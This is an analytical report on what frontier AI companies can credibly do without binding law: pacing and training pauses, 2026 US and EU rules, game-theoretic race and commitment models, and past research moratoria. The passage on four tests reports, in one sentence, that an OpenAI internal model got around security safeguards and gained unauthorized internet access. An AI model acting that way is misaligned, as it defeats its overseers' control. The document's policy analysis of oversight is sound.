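# What AI companies can credibly do on their own before binding rules exist

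## The gap before binding rules and what a company can do in it

A few companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which the industry calls frontier models. The best known are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; Google DeepMind; and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Several of their leaders have warned that such models could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that developers might lose control of them. The companies have also made various promises to postpone training a new model, hold back a finished one, or stop if a model proves too dangerous. No US federal statute requires them to do any of this.

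On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. Amodei calls this pacing, and distinguishes it from halting. Within nine hours Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the idea (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Late that night David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI adviser until March and still chaired the president's council of science advisers, replied that if the companies wanted to slow down, they should do so without waiting for the government. If they did not, Sacks wrote, the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an industry's attempt to bend regulation to its own advantage.

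Sacks objected mainly to what the companies wanted alongside a slowdown. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that he told them to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would displace product liability, which makes sellers pay for harm caused by defective products. On this view, liability and market pressure already discipline the industry.

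Sacks is largely right on the legal point. Antitrust law restrains agreements between competitors, so it does not stop one company from deciding by itself to delay training its next model. Altman accepted this, saying that OpenAI needed neither legislation nor an antitrust exemption before it addressed safety. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but cited competition with one another, the White House's wish to keep its edge over China, and the prospect of record stock-market listings as obstacles. Amodei adds a limit that no domestic law would remove. He argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, which is the time those projects would need to match the best American models. If the American companies slow down by more than that, projects that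 did not slow down will overtake them.

The inference about motives is weaker. A company may sincerely want everybody to slow down and still judge that slowing down alone would only let a less careful competitor take its place, so refusing the dare would not have proved bad faith. The political scientist David Karpf distrusts the companies as much as Sacks does but draws the opposite conclusion, that government should set the pace. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned, and points out that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's listing.

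Both companies eventually postponed some training. OpenAI delayed work on its most powerful models in September, and on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would not begin training its next one until January at the earliest, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. So a company can restrain itself without a law, but it is much less clear how far it will go while its rivals carry on, or why anyone else should rely on its restraint.

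### Unilateral and credible

A unilateral measure is a restraint that a company adopts without a law requiring it and without waiting for rivals to agree. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), makes a similar distinction across its three proposed steps. Anthropic took the first step, admitting outside evaluators, on its own. The second step, common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, requires the companies to coordinate, and Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. The third step requires agreement between governments, including China's.

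A joint pledge, in which several companies make the same promise, belongs with the second step. Each company can point to the others when its own resolve weakens. One example is the accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump at the end of September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary text on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reduces its terms to pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

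Some unilateral proposals depend partly on what rivals do. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which one company stops its capability research, moves the staff to safety and product work, and resumes if its pause does not lead others to pause. This is still unilateral, since the company stops first and rivals affect only how long it stays stopped. Irving argues that acting alone has a practical advantage because the company can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, while a negotiated pause would need a definition that fits every company. Irving also acknowledges a drawback of the condition. The company must promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies do not usually do.

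A measure that a company takes on its own can be worth very little. Outsiders need a credible commitment, meaning a promise they have reason to believe, either because they would see the company break it and the company would suffer as a result, or because keeping it is in the company's interest anyway. A breach can be seen without hurting the company, as the argument over evaluators shows. Amodei compares evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without such backing can reveal a breach, but the consequences depend on how much customers, staff, investors or courts care.

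### Five families of measure

The restraints that companies have offered fall into five families, which differ in what the company gives up and at what stage.

A training pause is a halt or postponement in building a new model. Anthropic, for example, moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and its methods for making models behave as intended. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

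In a deployment delay, a company holds back a model it has already trained, either from the public or from its own staff. Anthropic, for example, has said that after training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to improve later ones. Customers might never notice an internal delay like this, but it matters because AI now does part of the work of building AI, so a new model can speed up the development of its successor. A restricted release is a milder measure, in which the company gives selected users access to the model and makes everyone else wait.

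A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which a company says it will add safeguards or stop. Companies publish these thresholds in documents called frontier safety frameworks. The 2024 version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, called for stricter safeguards once a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Such a promise doesn't restrain the company until a model reaches the threshold, so it is easy to make and hard to judge before then.

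Outside inspection lets somebody else check whether a company is doing what it said, though it does not slow the company down by itself. The strongest current form is the embedded evaluator, who comes from an independent body such as the nonprofit METR and works inside the company with access like an employee's, including a badge and a company laptop. Sacks has questioned whether METR is independent enough for this role.

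That leaves the published pledge, a public statement of what a company will or will not do, with no mechanism attached. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), gives a clear example. Amodei thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and adds in parentheses that if Anthropic ever came to believe differently, "we would stop". The promise is sweeping, but it depends on a belief held inside the company, and nobody outside could tell whether that belief had changed.

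Companies often combine the families. For example, a threshold may trigger a training pause, and an evaluator may verify it. The families still need separate treatment because a company can be reliable about one and unreliable about another.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Congress has not passed a frontier-safety law. By mid-September 2026, House committees had approved eleven AI bills, but none had reached the floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious proposals as of 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much more they would require.

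The FRONTIER Act is the oldest and least prescriptive proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a bill with audits, incident reports and risk assessments for the largest developers, and with uniform national standards meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Representative Lori Trahan, an original cosponsor, has since proposed a revision that preserves stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against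 third parties, and allow the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

None of this will bind anyone soon. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take another 18 months to start, so even if the new Congress passed it in its first weeks, they would begin around the middle of 2028. At their recent pace, AI companies would release several generations of models before then.

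The executive branch has moved faster, though without making rules. In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump called for a voluntary framework that would let the government see top models up to 30 days before release. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, credits the order with creating the basic structure of a workable regime but faults it for not making the regime mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. By mid-October the administration had still not published the framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish even which models it covered.

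State laws are binding, but they mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and lets the state seek penalties from a company that doesn't follow its own framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists both, along with Illinois's SB 315, among the transparency laws that Anthropic helped to pass, and argues that transparency is no longer enough to address the risks. He proposes rules modeled on aircraft regulation, with mandatory testing and a government power to block release.

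The EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a binding frontier-safety rule. Since August 2025 it has required companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them, assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under the Act as adopted, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A separate European change, effective 9 December 2026, makes standalone software a product subject to strict liability, so an injured person need not prove that the maker was at fault. Sacks would rely on roughly this kind of liability.

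AI companies already have legal obligations. Some American states require them to disclose information, Europe requires them to manage risks, and they owe damages to people their products injure. But none of these laws sets a level of capability at which a company must stop training, or a period for which it must hold back a finished model. Each company still makes those decisions itself, and most of its promises concern them.

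### Restraint under government pressure

Twice in 2026, AI companies restricted access to their models after a government order or request, which can look like voluntary restraint. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on which technologies may leave the country, against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the measure as a directive to halt foreign use of the models. Anthropic withdrew both and restored them on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. Conner calls the resulting arrangement a licensing system in practice, although Trump's executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

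Anthropic withdrew the model under a legal order. Its compliance shows that the government can take a frontier model off the market within days, but it does not show whether Anthropic would have given up nineteen days of sales voluntarily.

GPT-5.6 is less clear-cut, because a company can refuse a request. No statute required OpenAI to restrict the release, which took the same form as any other restricted release. But the request came from a government that showed in June what it could do to a company's models, and OpenAI had every reason to consider that. OpenAI may have agreed because of its own judgement of the risk, fear of an order, or a wish for good relations with Washington, and the outcome would have looked the same in each case. Its agreement is therefore not evidence of what a company does when left to itself.

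The government can also come to demand a measure that a company began voluntarily. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on 12 September, when nothing required them. The accord at the end of that month encouraged similar steps across the industry, and a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues reported. Hiring a first auditor this month therefore reveals less about a company's intentions than admitting outside evaluators in the autumn did.

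### Four tests of a promise

Four questions help to decide how much weight a unilateral measure can bear.

One test of a commitment's credibility is whether outsiders can see a breach. They can usually tell whether a company has released a product, but they can't easily tell whether it has started a training run, and it is almost impossible for them to see whether it waited two weeks before using a model internally. This is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pace. Even embedded evaluators couldn't see a breach of a promise that depends on the company's own state of mind.

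The credibility of a commitment also depends on what the company would lose by breaking it. It may face a legal penalty, or lose customers, staff or investors. Sacks's preferred remedy, product liability, covers harm but not the broken promise itself, so a company that resumed training early and injured nobody would owe nothing, however great the risk it had taken.

The more a company must give up to keep a promise, the more we learn when it does, but the more tempted it is to break it. A company will probably keep an easy promise, but doing so may change little and is weak evidence of what the company would do under strain. The sacrifice is best measured against the company's lead. Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. For a company with a two-year lead,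 the same delay would be a small sacrifice.

The last consideration is what rivals did in the meantime. If they used the time to catch up, the measure may have changed who was ahead without slowing the field. If they adopted the same restraint, one company's decision had the same effect as a rule, at least for a while. Amodei has long relied on the second outcome, which he calls a "race to the top", in which good practice at one company attracts recruits and customers until others copy it. Altman's promise, soon after Amodei's, that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators fits that account. OpenAI's training delay in September fits it less well, because the company acted after one of its own internal models had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. That would have been a reason to delay training regardless of what Anthropic was doing.

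## What models of races and commitment predict

A company that considers holding back has to guess how its rivals will respond, while they make the same guess about it. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another. Its models show which assumptions make a pause by one company sensible and which make it futile, though they are not evidence of how any real company behaves. The result depends largely on how dangerous the next AI model is, how far ahead the leader is, how quickly rivals notice restraint and how much first place is worth.

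### Two versions of the race

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose once between pausing and racing. In the tables, A's payoff comes first and higher numbers are better. The first version is the prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B pauses, company A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way, so both get 2, although both would get 3 if they paused. Restraint by one side doesn't help, because even if A pauses first, publicly and permanently, B races and gets 4, leaving A with 1.

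The second version is called the stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here a company that races alone still wins the market, but it risks a disaster that would ruin it along with everyone else, so it prefers a joint pause. Each company now wants to do whatever the other does. If A stops first and B can see it, B gets 4 from stopping and 3 from racing, so it stops too. If they have to choose at the same moment, A should pause only if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to pause. That threshold depends on how badly a lone pauser fares. If a lone pauser got 0 instead of 1, A would need to be two-thirds sure that B would pause.

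People disagree about which table describes AI. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and Amodei agreed that this would be better but doubted that anyone could enforce it. Both answers fit a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes them to introduce a model in which the level of risk determines which table applies. If the risk is low compared with the profit from further progress, a company keeps going whatever its rival does. If the risk is high, a company wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states deciding whether to halt work on superintelligence, cites earlier writers who called that race a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post from August 2026, has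 sliders that let readers enter their own estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

Rival companies may assess the risks differently. Suppose company A fears disaster and has the payoffs of a stag hunt, so it prefers to pause if its rival does too. Company B thinks the danger is exaggerated and has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so it will race whatever A does. A knows this and will race as well. A pause by one company can therefore fail even if that company is sincere, and persuading B that the risk is real may do more good than any promise A could make.

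### Safety traded for speed

Real companies also have choices between stopping and racing at full speed. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice with several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity and *e* = 1 means that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

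Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. In one case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes more likely to win, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also raises the chance of disaster in the one case in *n* that the team would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. The two effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), up to the maximum of 1. More rivals and more enmity therefore mean less safety. A higher μ means more safety, because capability then counts for more than cutting corners.

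If every team knows every team's capability, only the gap Δ between the best two matters. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up would have to set its own safety Δ lower. Winning would then be worth *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the leader's equilibrium safety level. A leader that is far enough ahead takes full precautions, and one barely ahead of its rival takes almost none.

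In this model, knowledge can increase the risk of disaster. The probabilities below come from putting illustrative values, *e* = 1 and μ = 1.5, into Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 25% | 70% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 75% |
| Every team's capability | 52% | 75% |

There are exceptions. Full information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low. When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding rivals can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is then unlikely to win.

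*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more rivals mean more risk. In its model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). Splitting the same resources among more companies shifts them toward speed and raises the risk. Once the market is large enough, companies race even though each expects AGI's arrival to leave it worse off. Devices that let companies commit themselves improve outcomes in some of the environments studied.

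*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also treats the gap between the two states as essential, since the state that is ahead may pause from a position of strength, while the one behind is tempted to cut corners. If this carries over to companies, it is best to ask the leader for restraint, and to do so before its lead shrinks.

### Binding oneself

Nobody in the 2013 model can promise anything. The economist Thomas Schelling mainly studied promises and threats in bargaining and deterrence. A statement of intent becomes believable once the speaker has made it impossible, or at least disadvantageous, to do anything else. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so its enemy has to assume that it will fight. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls coming upon the idea in graduate school that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power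 to bind oneself".

*Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment*, a set of lecture notes, lists several ways to make a commitment credible. A party can reduce its own freedom of action by burning bridges or delegating the decision. It can leave the next move to the other side. It can also change its own payoffs, for instance by promising so publicly that going back on the promise would be humiliating. An AI company might lease out the computers it would have used for training, let an outside auditor decide when to resume training, or announce a date that journalists can check.

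A company that commits to a pause binds itself to give way, unlike Schelling's army, which burns its bridge so that the enemy will give way. In the prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional commitment to pause is the worst thing A could do, because B can then race without fear of a response. A needs to commit instead to pausing only as long as B does. If B expects A to follow this rule and to notice quickly if B races, B is choosing between 3 (both pause) and 2 (both race), so it pauses. In the stag hunt, an unconditional promise to pause works, and the harder it is to reverse the better, since B's only worry was that A might race.

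A company can also show outsiders that it is careful by making a sacrifice that a reckless company would not make. Saying that it cares about safety proves little, because any company can say so. Suppose that a company loses 5 in position by delaying, that a careful company gets 2 of this back because it values the accidents avoided, and that a reckless one gets nothing back. If a reputation for care is worth 4, the careful company gains 1 by delaying and the reckless one loses 1, so only the careful company delays and outsiders can tell the two apart. If the reputation were worth 6, both would delay and outsiders would learn nothing. The signal therefore works only if the reckless company loses more from the delay than the careful one does, and if the reward for looking careful is not too large.

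### How quickly rivals notice

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* combines the burned bridge with the stag hunt. In its model, two companies advance at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a company that stops cannot restart. Progress risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits. If each company sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past the point where further progress would no longer be worth the risk to it even if its rival stood still. A company can stop there because it knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

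Stopping first is less attractive when the rival is slow to notice. Until it does, the company that stopped has a product that no longer improves, while its rival's product keeps getting better and the rival's work still exposes it to the risk of disaster. In the simplest version of the model, stopping first is worthwhile only if news arrives faster than a critical rate, *r*α/(λ − α + β). Here *r* is the discount rate, λ the risk of disaster per period, α the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. With Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative values (0.1, 1, 0.5 and 0.25), the critical rate is 1/15, so the rival must notice within 15 periods on average. If news is slower than that, racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium.

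Faster detection can make companies less likely to stop when they don't trust each other enough. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each company thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. If a company can quickly detect that its rival has stopped, it is tempted to keep going until that happens, and if both wait, neither stops. At intermediate levels of trust, increasing transparency can first eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop at once, and then make it worthwhile to stop first only when detection is very fast.

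Armstrong and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite result, that knowledge made matters worse, because they modeled a different situation. Their teams learn how strong a rival is and then choose once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies learn whether a rival has stopped and can react. Together, the two results favor inspectors who confirm that a company is keeping its promise without revealing how good its models are.

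*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models something closer to what Amodei calls pacing. Companies choose a speed, which they can change at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. There is danger whenever the best model is ahead of what safety research can handle, so a pause remains dangerous until safety research catches up. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. When it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria. When it is high, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

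In one modeled case of intermediate risk, a company with a small lead slows to the pace of safety research while its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced at once. The slowdown reduces its value by about 1.5% in exchange for a brief period of safety, and a profit-maximizing company in the model will not accept even that small loss.

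When Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building an AI model and releasing it, a company can speed up in secret and build a lasting lead before its rival responds. At intermediate risk, pacing holds only if the lag is below a certain length. They suggest embedded evaluators would help by shortening the lag.

### A six-week delay with a three-month lead

Some arithmetic shows how these forces combine. The figures below are illustrative, although the six-week delay is close to the one Anthropic announced in November.

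Company A is ready to finish its next model. It expects B to match it in three months, but B is equally likely to do so at any time in the next six months. Being first is worth $20 billion to A. If A delays by six weeks, or 1.5 months, and B carries on as before, the chance that B gets there first is 1.5/6, or 25%. A's expected loss is a quarter of $20 billion, which is $5 billion.

More generally, for delays shorter than twice the lead,

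expected loss = *V* × (1 − *m*) × *d* / (2*L*)

where *V* is the value of being first, *d* the delay, *L* the lead and *m* the share of the delay that B matches. If B responds by speeding up, *m* is negative.

| A's lead | B speeds up by two weeks | B carries on | B matches half the delay | B matches it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | $13.3bn | $10bn | $5bn | 0 |
| 3 months | $6.7bn | $5bn | $2.5bn | 0 |
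| 6 months | $3.3bn | $2.5bn | $1.3bn | 0 |
| 12 months | $1.7bn | $1.3bn | $0.6bn | 0 |

A can weigh this loss against what it gains from the extra safety work. Suppose six weeks of that work cut the chance of an accident that would cost A $40 billion from 10% to 5%, a gain worth $2 billion. With a three-month lead, A breaks even if B matches 60% of the delay, or about three and a half weeks. If A expects B to match either the whole delay or none of it, A needs to be 60% confident that B will match it. If A also loses $0.5 billion in sales while it waits, whatever B does, it needs to be 70% confident.

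If B ignores the delay altogether, A breaks even only if it has a lead of seven and a half months or if being first is worth no more than $8 billion. Slowing down alone costs a company more when competition for first place is fiercer.

Most of the $5 billion that A loses goes to B, so it isn't a loss to society. The public's main concern is that B may be more careless. Suppose that only the first model to arrive is dangerous. Without the delay, A's model arrives first and the chance of an accident is 10%. With the delay, there is a 75% chance that A's model still arrives first, now with a 5% accident risk, and a 25% chance that B's does. The delay lowers the total risk unless B's model is more than 25% likely to cause an accident, which is two and a half times the risk of A's model without the delay. If A's lead were only six weeks, the threshold would drop to 15%. The common objection that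 slowing down hands the race to someone worse therefore holds only if the rival is much worse or the lead is very short. On these figures, a delay that B ignores would make the public safer but still cost A a net $3 billion.

### Conditional promises

The example treats B's response as given, but a company could try to influence that response by making its own restraint conditional. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines when such promises survive. It uses evolutionary game theory, which doesn't assume that anyone calculates an equilibrium. In the model, 100 simulated developers interact in pairs, and those who do badly tend to copy those who do well.

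Developers race in pairs for a large prize. Safe development costs extra and proceeds at speed 1, while unsafe development proceeds at a higher speed *s* but may end in a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. If everyone is unsafe, the prize arrives *s* times as fast but survives only with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance of disaster. Safety is therefore better for the group when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*. But imitation favors safety only when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), because an unsafe developer also takes the whole prize from a safe one. With *s* = 1.5, the group is better off safe only when the chance of disaster exceeds 33%, but developers left to themselves choose safety only above 78%, so commitments are needed between those two thresholds.

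Han and colleagues then let developers promise safety in advance. Some promise and keep their word, and some promise and cheat. Two other types refuse to promise, one behaving safely and the other unsafely. A fifth type promises, keeps its word only if the other side has promised too, and punishes cheats by slowing them down, which also slows its own development. In the lower part of the middle zone, this fifth type comes to dominate, even when punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat. Safety is more common, though, when punishing slows the punisher a little and the cheat a lot. When punishment is inefficient, some cheats may survive. An outside institution can do the punishing instead, with similar results.

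Han and colleagues argue that this arrangement is better than punishing all unsafe development, which would also discourage risk-taking that benefits the group. But the group includes only the developers. A 30% chance of disaster is acceptable in the model because the only loss is the developer's own. For the dangers that AI companies describe, recklessness would be harmless in far fewer cases. The result about promises is more useful. The promise that works is conditional and backed by punishment, unlike a company's announcement that it will be careful whatever others do. Some companies' safety policies include such a condition, called a competitor clause, but no punishment.

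In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI propose a practical scheme, with four versions, for pausing AI development. Companies would test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and on similar models, and other developers would do the same once notified. They would resume when the capabilities had been studied and adequate safeguards were in place.

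| Version | Who monitors | What a company risks by not pausing |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody formally; whistleblowers and the public | Criticism |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | Contractual penalties |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor, hired by all of them | Breach of its contract with the auditor |
| Required pausing | A regulator | Fines |

Alaga and Schuett expect the wholly voluntary version to hold only while public pressure outweighs money, prestige and national interest, which is least likely when the stakes are highest. Pressure may also fade if pauses are rare. They rank this version last, as a stopgap, although it is the easiest to start. A contract between companies adds a penalty, but a company might choose to pay it, and the agreement might break antitrust law. They see the most promise in a shared auditor, which could pass on news of a failed test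 without competitors talking to each other. Companies might accept that version only if they trusted the auditor, thought its tests objective enough and saw their main competitors take part, and even then they might not. They think only the fourth version could ensure the highest level of compliance, and they want it eventually.

Alaga and Schuett also foresee abuse. A leading company might dishonestly trigger a pause to keep rivals from catching up, and where companies use different auditors, a lagging company might do the same to catch up. They thought the worry that China would use a pause to close the gap was overblown, partly because Chinese companies then had less incentive to build frontier models. That reason is much weaker now that the American lead is so short.

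### Restraint that forestalls law

A company may be more concerned with legislators than with rivals. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model an industry whose customers could campaign for regulation, but only at a cost to themselves. The industry can prevent the campaign by restraining itself just enough that campaigning is no longer worthwhile for customers.

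Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public, and getting it passed would take time, money and organization worth 4. The public would gain 6 overall, so a voluntary measure worth slightly more than 6 is enough to keep it from campaigning. The industry avoids a stricter law and the expense of fighting it. The public gets a weaker measure than the law, but is slightly better off than if it had campaigned and won. If organizing becomes easier and the effort needed falls to 1, the industry has to offer slightly more than 9. Companies should therefore restrain themselves more when the threat of regulation grows, and Maxwell and colleagues find this in data on toxic chemicals, where companies cut their releases more as membership of conservation groups rose.

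Self-regulation that prevents a law can leave everybody better off, as long as the public judges the offer correctly and the offer lasts. The public can lose if it greatly overestimates a measure's value, a serious possibility when only the company knows what its safeguards do. It also loses if the restraint lapses once the threat of a law has passed. A factory rebuilt to emit less will probably stay cleaner, but an AI company can restart training in an afternoon. The bargain also leaves out people who could be harmed but have no part in the campaign for a law, such as those in other countries.

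Voluntary action can forestall regulation even if the public isn't calculating. In experiments with voters, activists and government officials, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, found that fairly modest voluntary environmental programs made all three groups less inclined to seek strict rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. A pause by a single AI company is thus less likely to reduce the pressure on Congress than a pledge signed by all of them.

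A company's motives are hard to infer from its voluntary restraint. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* mentions a more innocent explanation for voluntary environmentalism, which is that pollution may be a symptom of waste, so cutting it also cuts costs. A training delay that fixes a company's security could pay for itself in the same way. The forestalling model also doesn't easily explain why a company would restrain itself while asking for binding rules, unless it hopes for milder rules than it would otherwise get.

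### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that companies know the risk, or at least agree about it. In practice, companies disagree widely, and what they learn during a pause may change their minds. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also assumes that safety research advances at the same rate whatever the companies do. But a company that pauses can move its researchers to safety work, as Irving proposes, and a pause is more useful if it speeds up that work.

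Restraint is also harder to sustain with more competitors. Two companies can watch each other and retaliate, but among five it is harder to tell who abandoned restraint, and punishing one means racing against all. In the model that Han and colleagues use, the range of conditions under which developers choose safety on their own disappears as the number of competitors grows.

A lead can also be worth more once AI does much of the research. The six-week example leaves this out, because it values a month's lead the same whenever it occurs. If a better model helps to build the next one faster, a company that falls six weeks behind may then fall further behind, and lose more than the table shows. The same feedback makes a pause before such a model more valuable to everyone else, because safety work is most likely to lag at that point.

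In these models, every company is a single decision-maker that maximizes profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about the harm to society. Real companies have founders who say they care, investors who may not, and employees who can resign or talk to the press. A promise that the company would profit from breaking may still hold because the people who would have to break it refuse.

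## Past voluntary moratoria in gene splicing, flu research and facial recognition

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, put off a promising experiment because a colleague telephoned to say that it was dangerous. No law barred the experiment, and other laboratories were free to try it. Two years later Berg helped turn this private decision into a voluntary moratorium, an announced halt to an activity by those who carry it out, without legal compulsion. Later researchers and companies have followed the example, and the signatories of the 2023 open letter calling for an AI pause cited precedents from biology. The word "moratorium" sometimes means only "a ban I don't want to call a ban", as Cook-Deegan points out in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission.

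### Gene splicing, 1974 to 1976

Berg's laboratory had joined DNA from a virus that causes tumors in rodents to genes from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Biologists call such combinations recombinant DNA. The caller, Robert Pollack, feared that bacteria carrying the virus's genes might escape and cause cancer in people. Grace (2015) recounts in *The Asilomar Conference* that Berg reacted with some annoyance and disbelief, but consulted colleagues and shelved the work. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen introduced a much simpler technique that allowed many laboratories to do similar experiments, so one scientist's restraint was no longer enough.

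The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg for advice, and in July 1974 a committee of eleven that he chaired published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. For experiments with ordinary animal DNA, the committee asked only for caution. It admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that scientists would have to postpone or perhaps abandon worthwhile work. Boyer and Cohen both signed, so the request came partly from the people best placed to exploit the new technique. Grace adds that the committee kept its list short partly so that others would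 be more likely to accept it.

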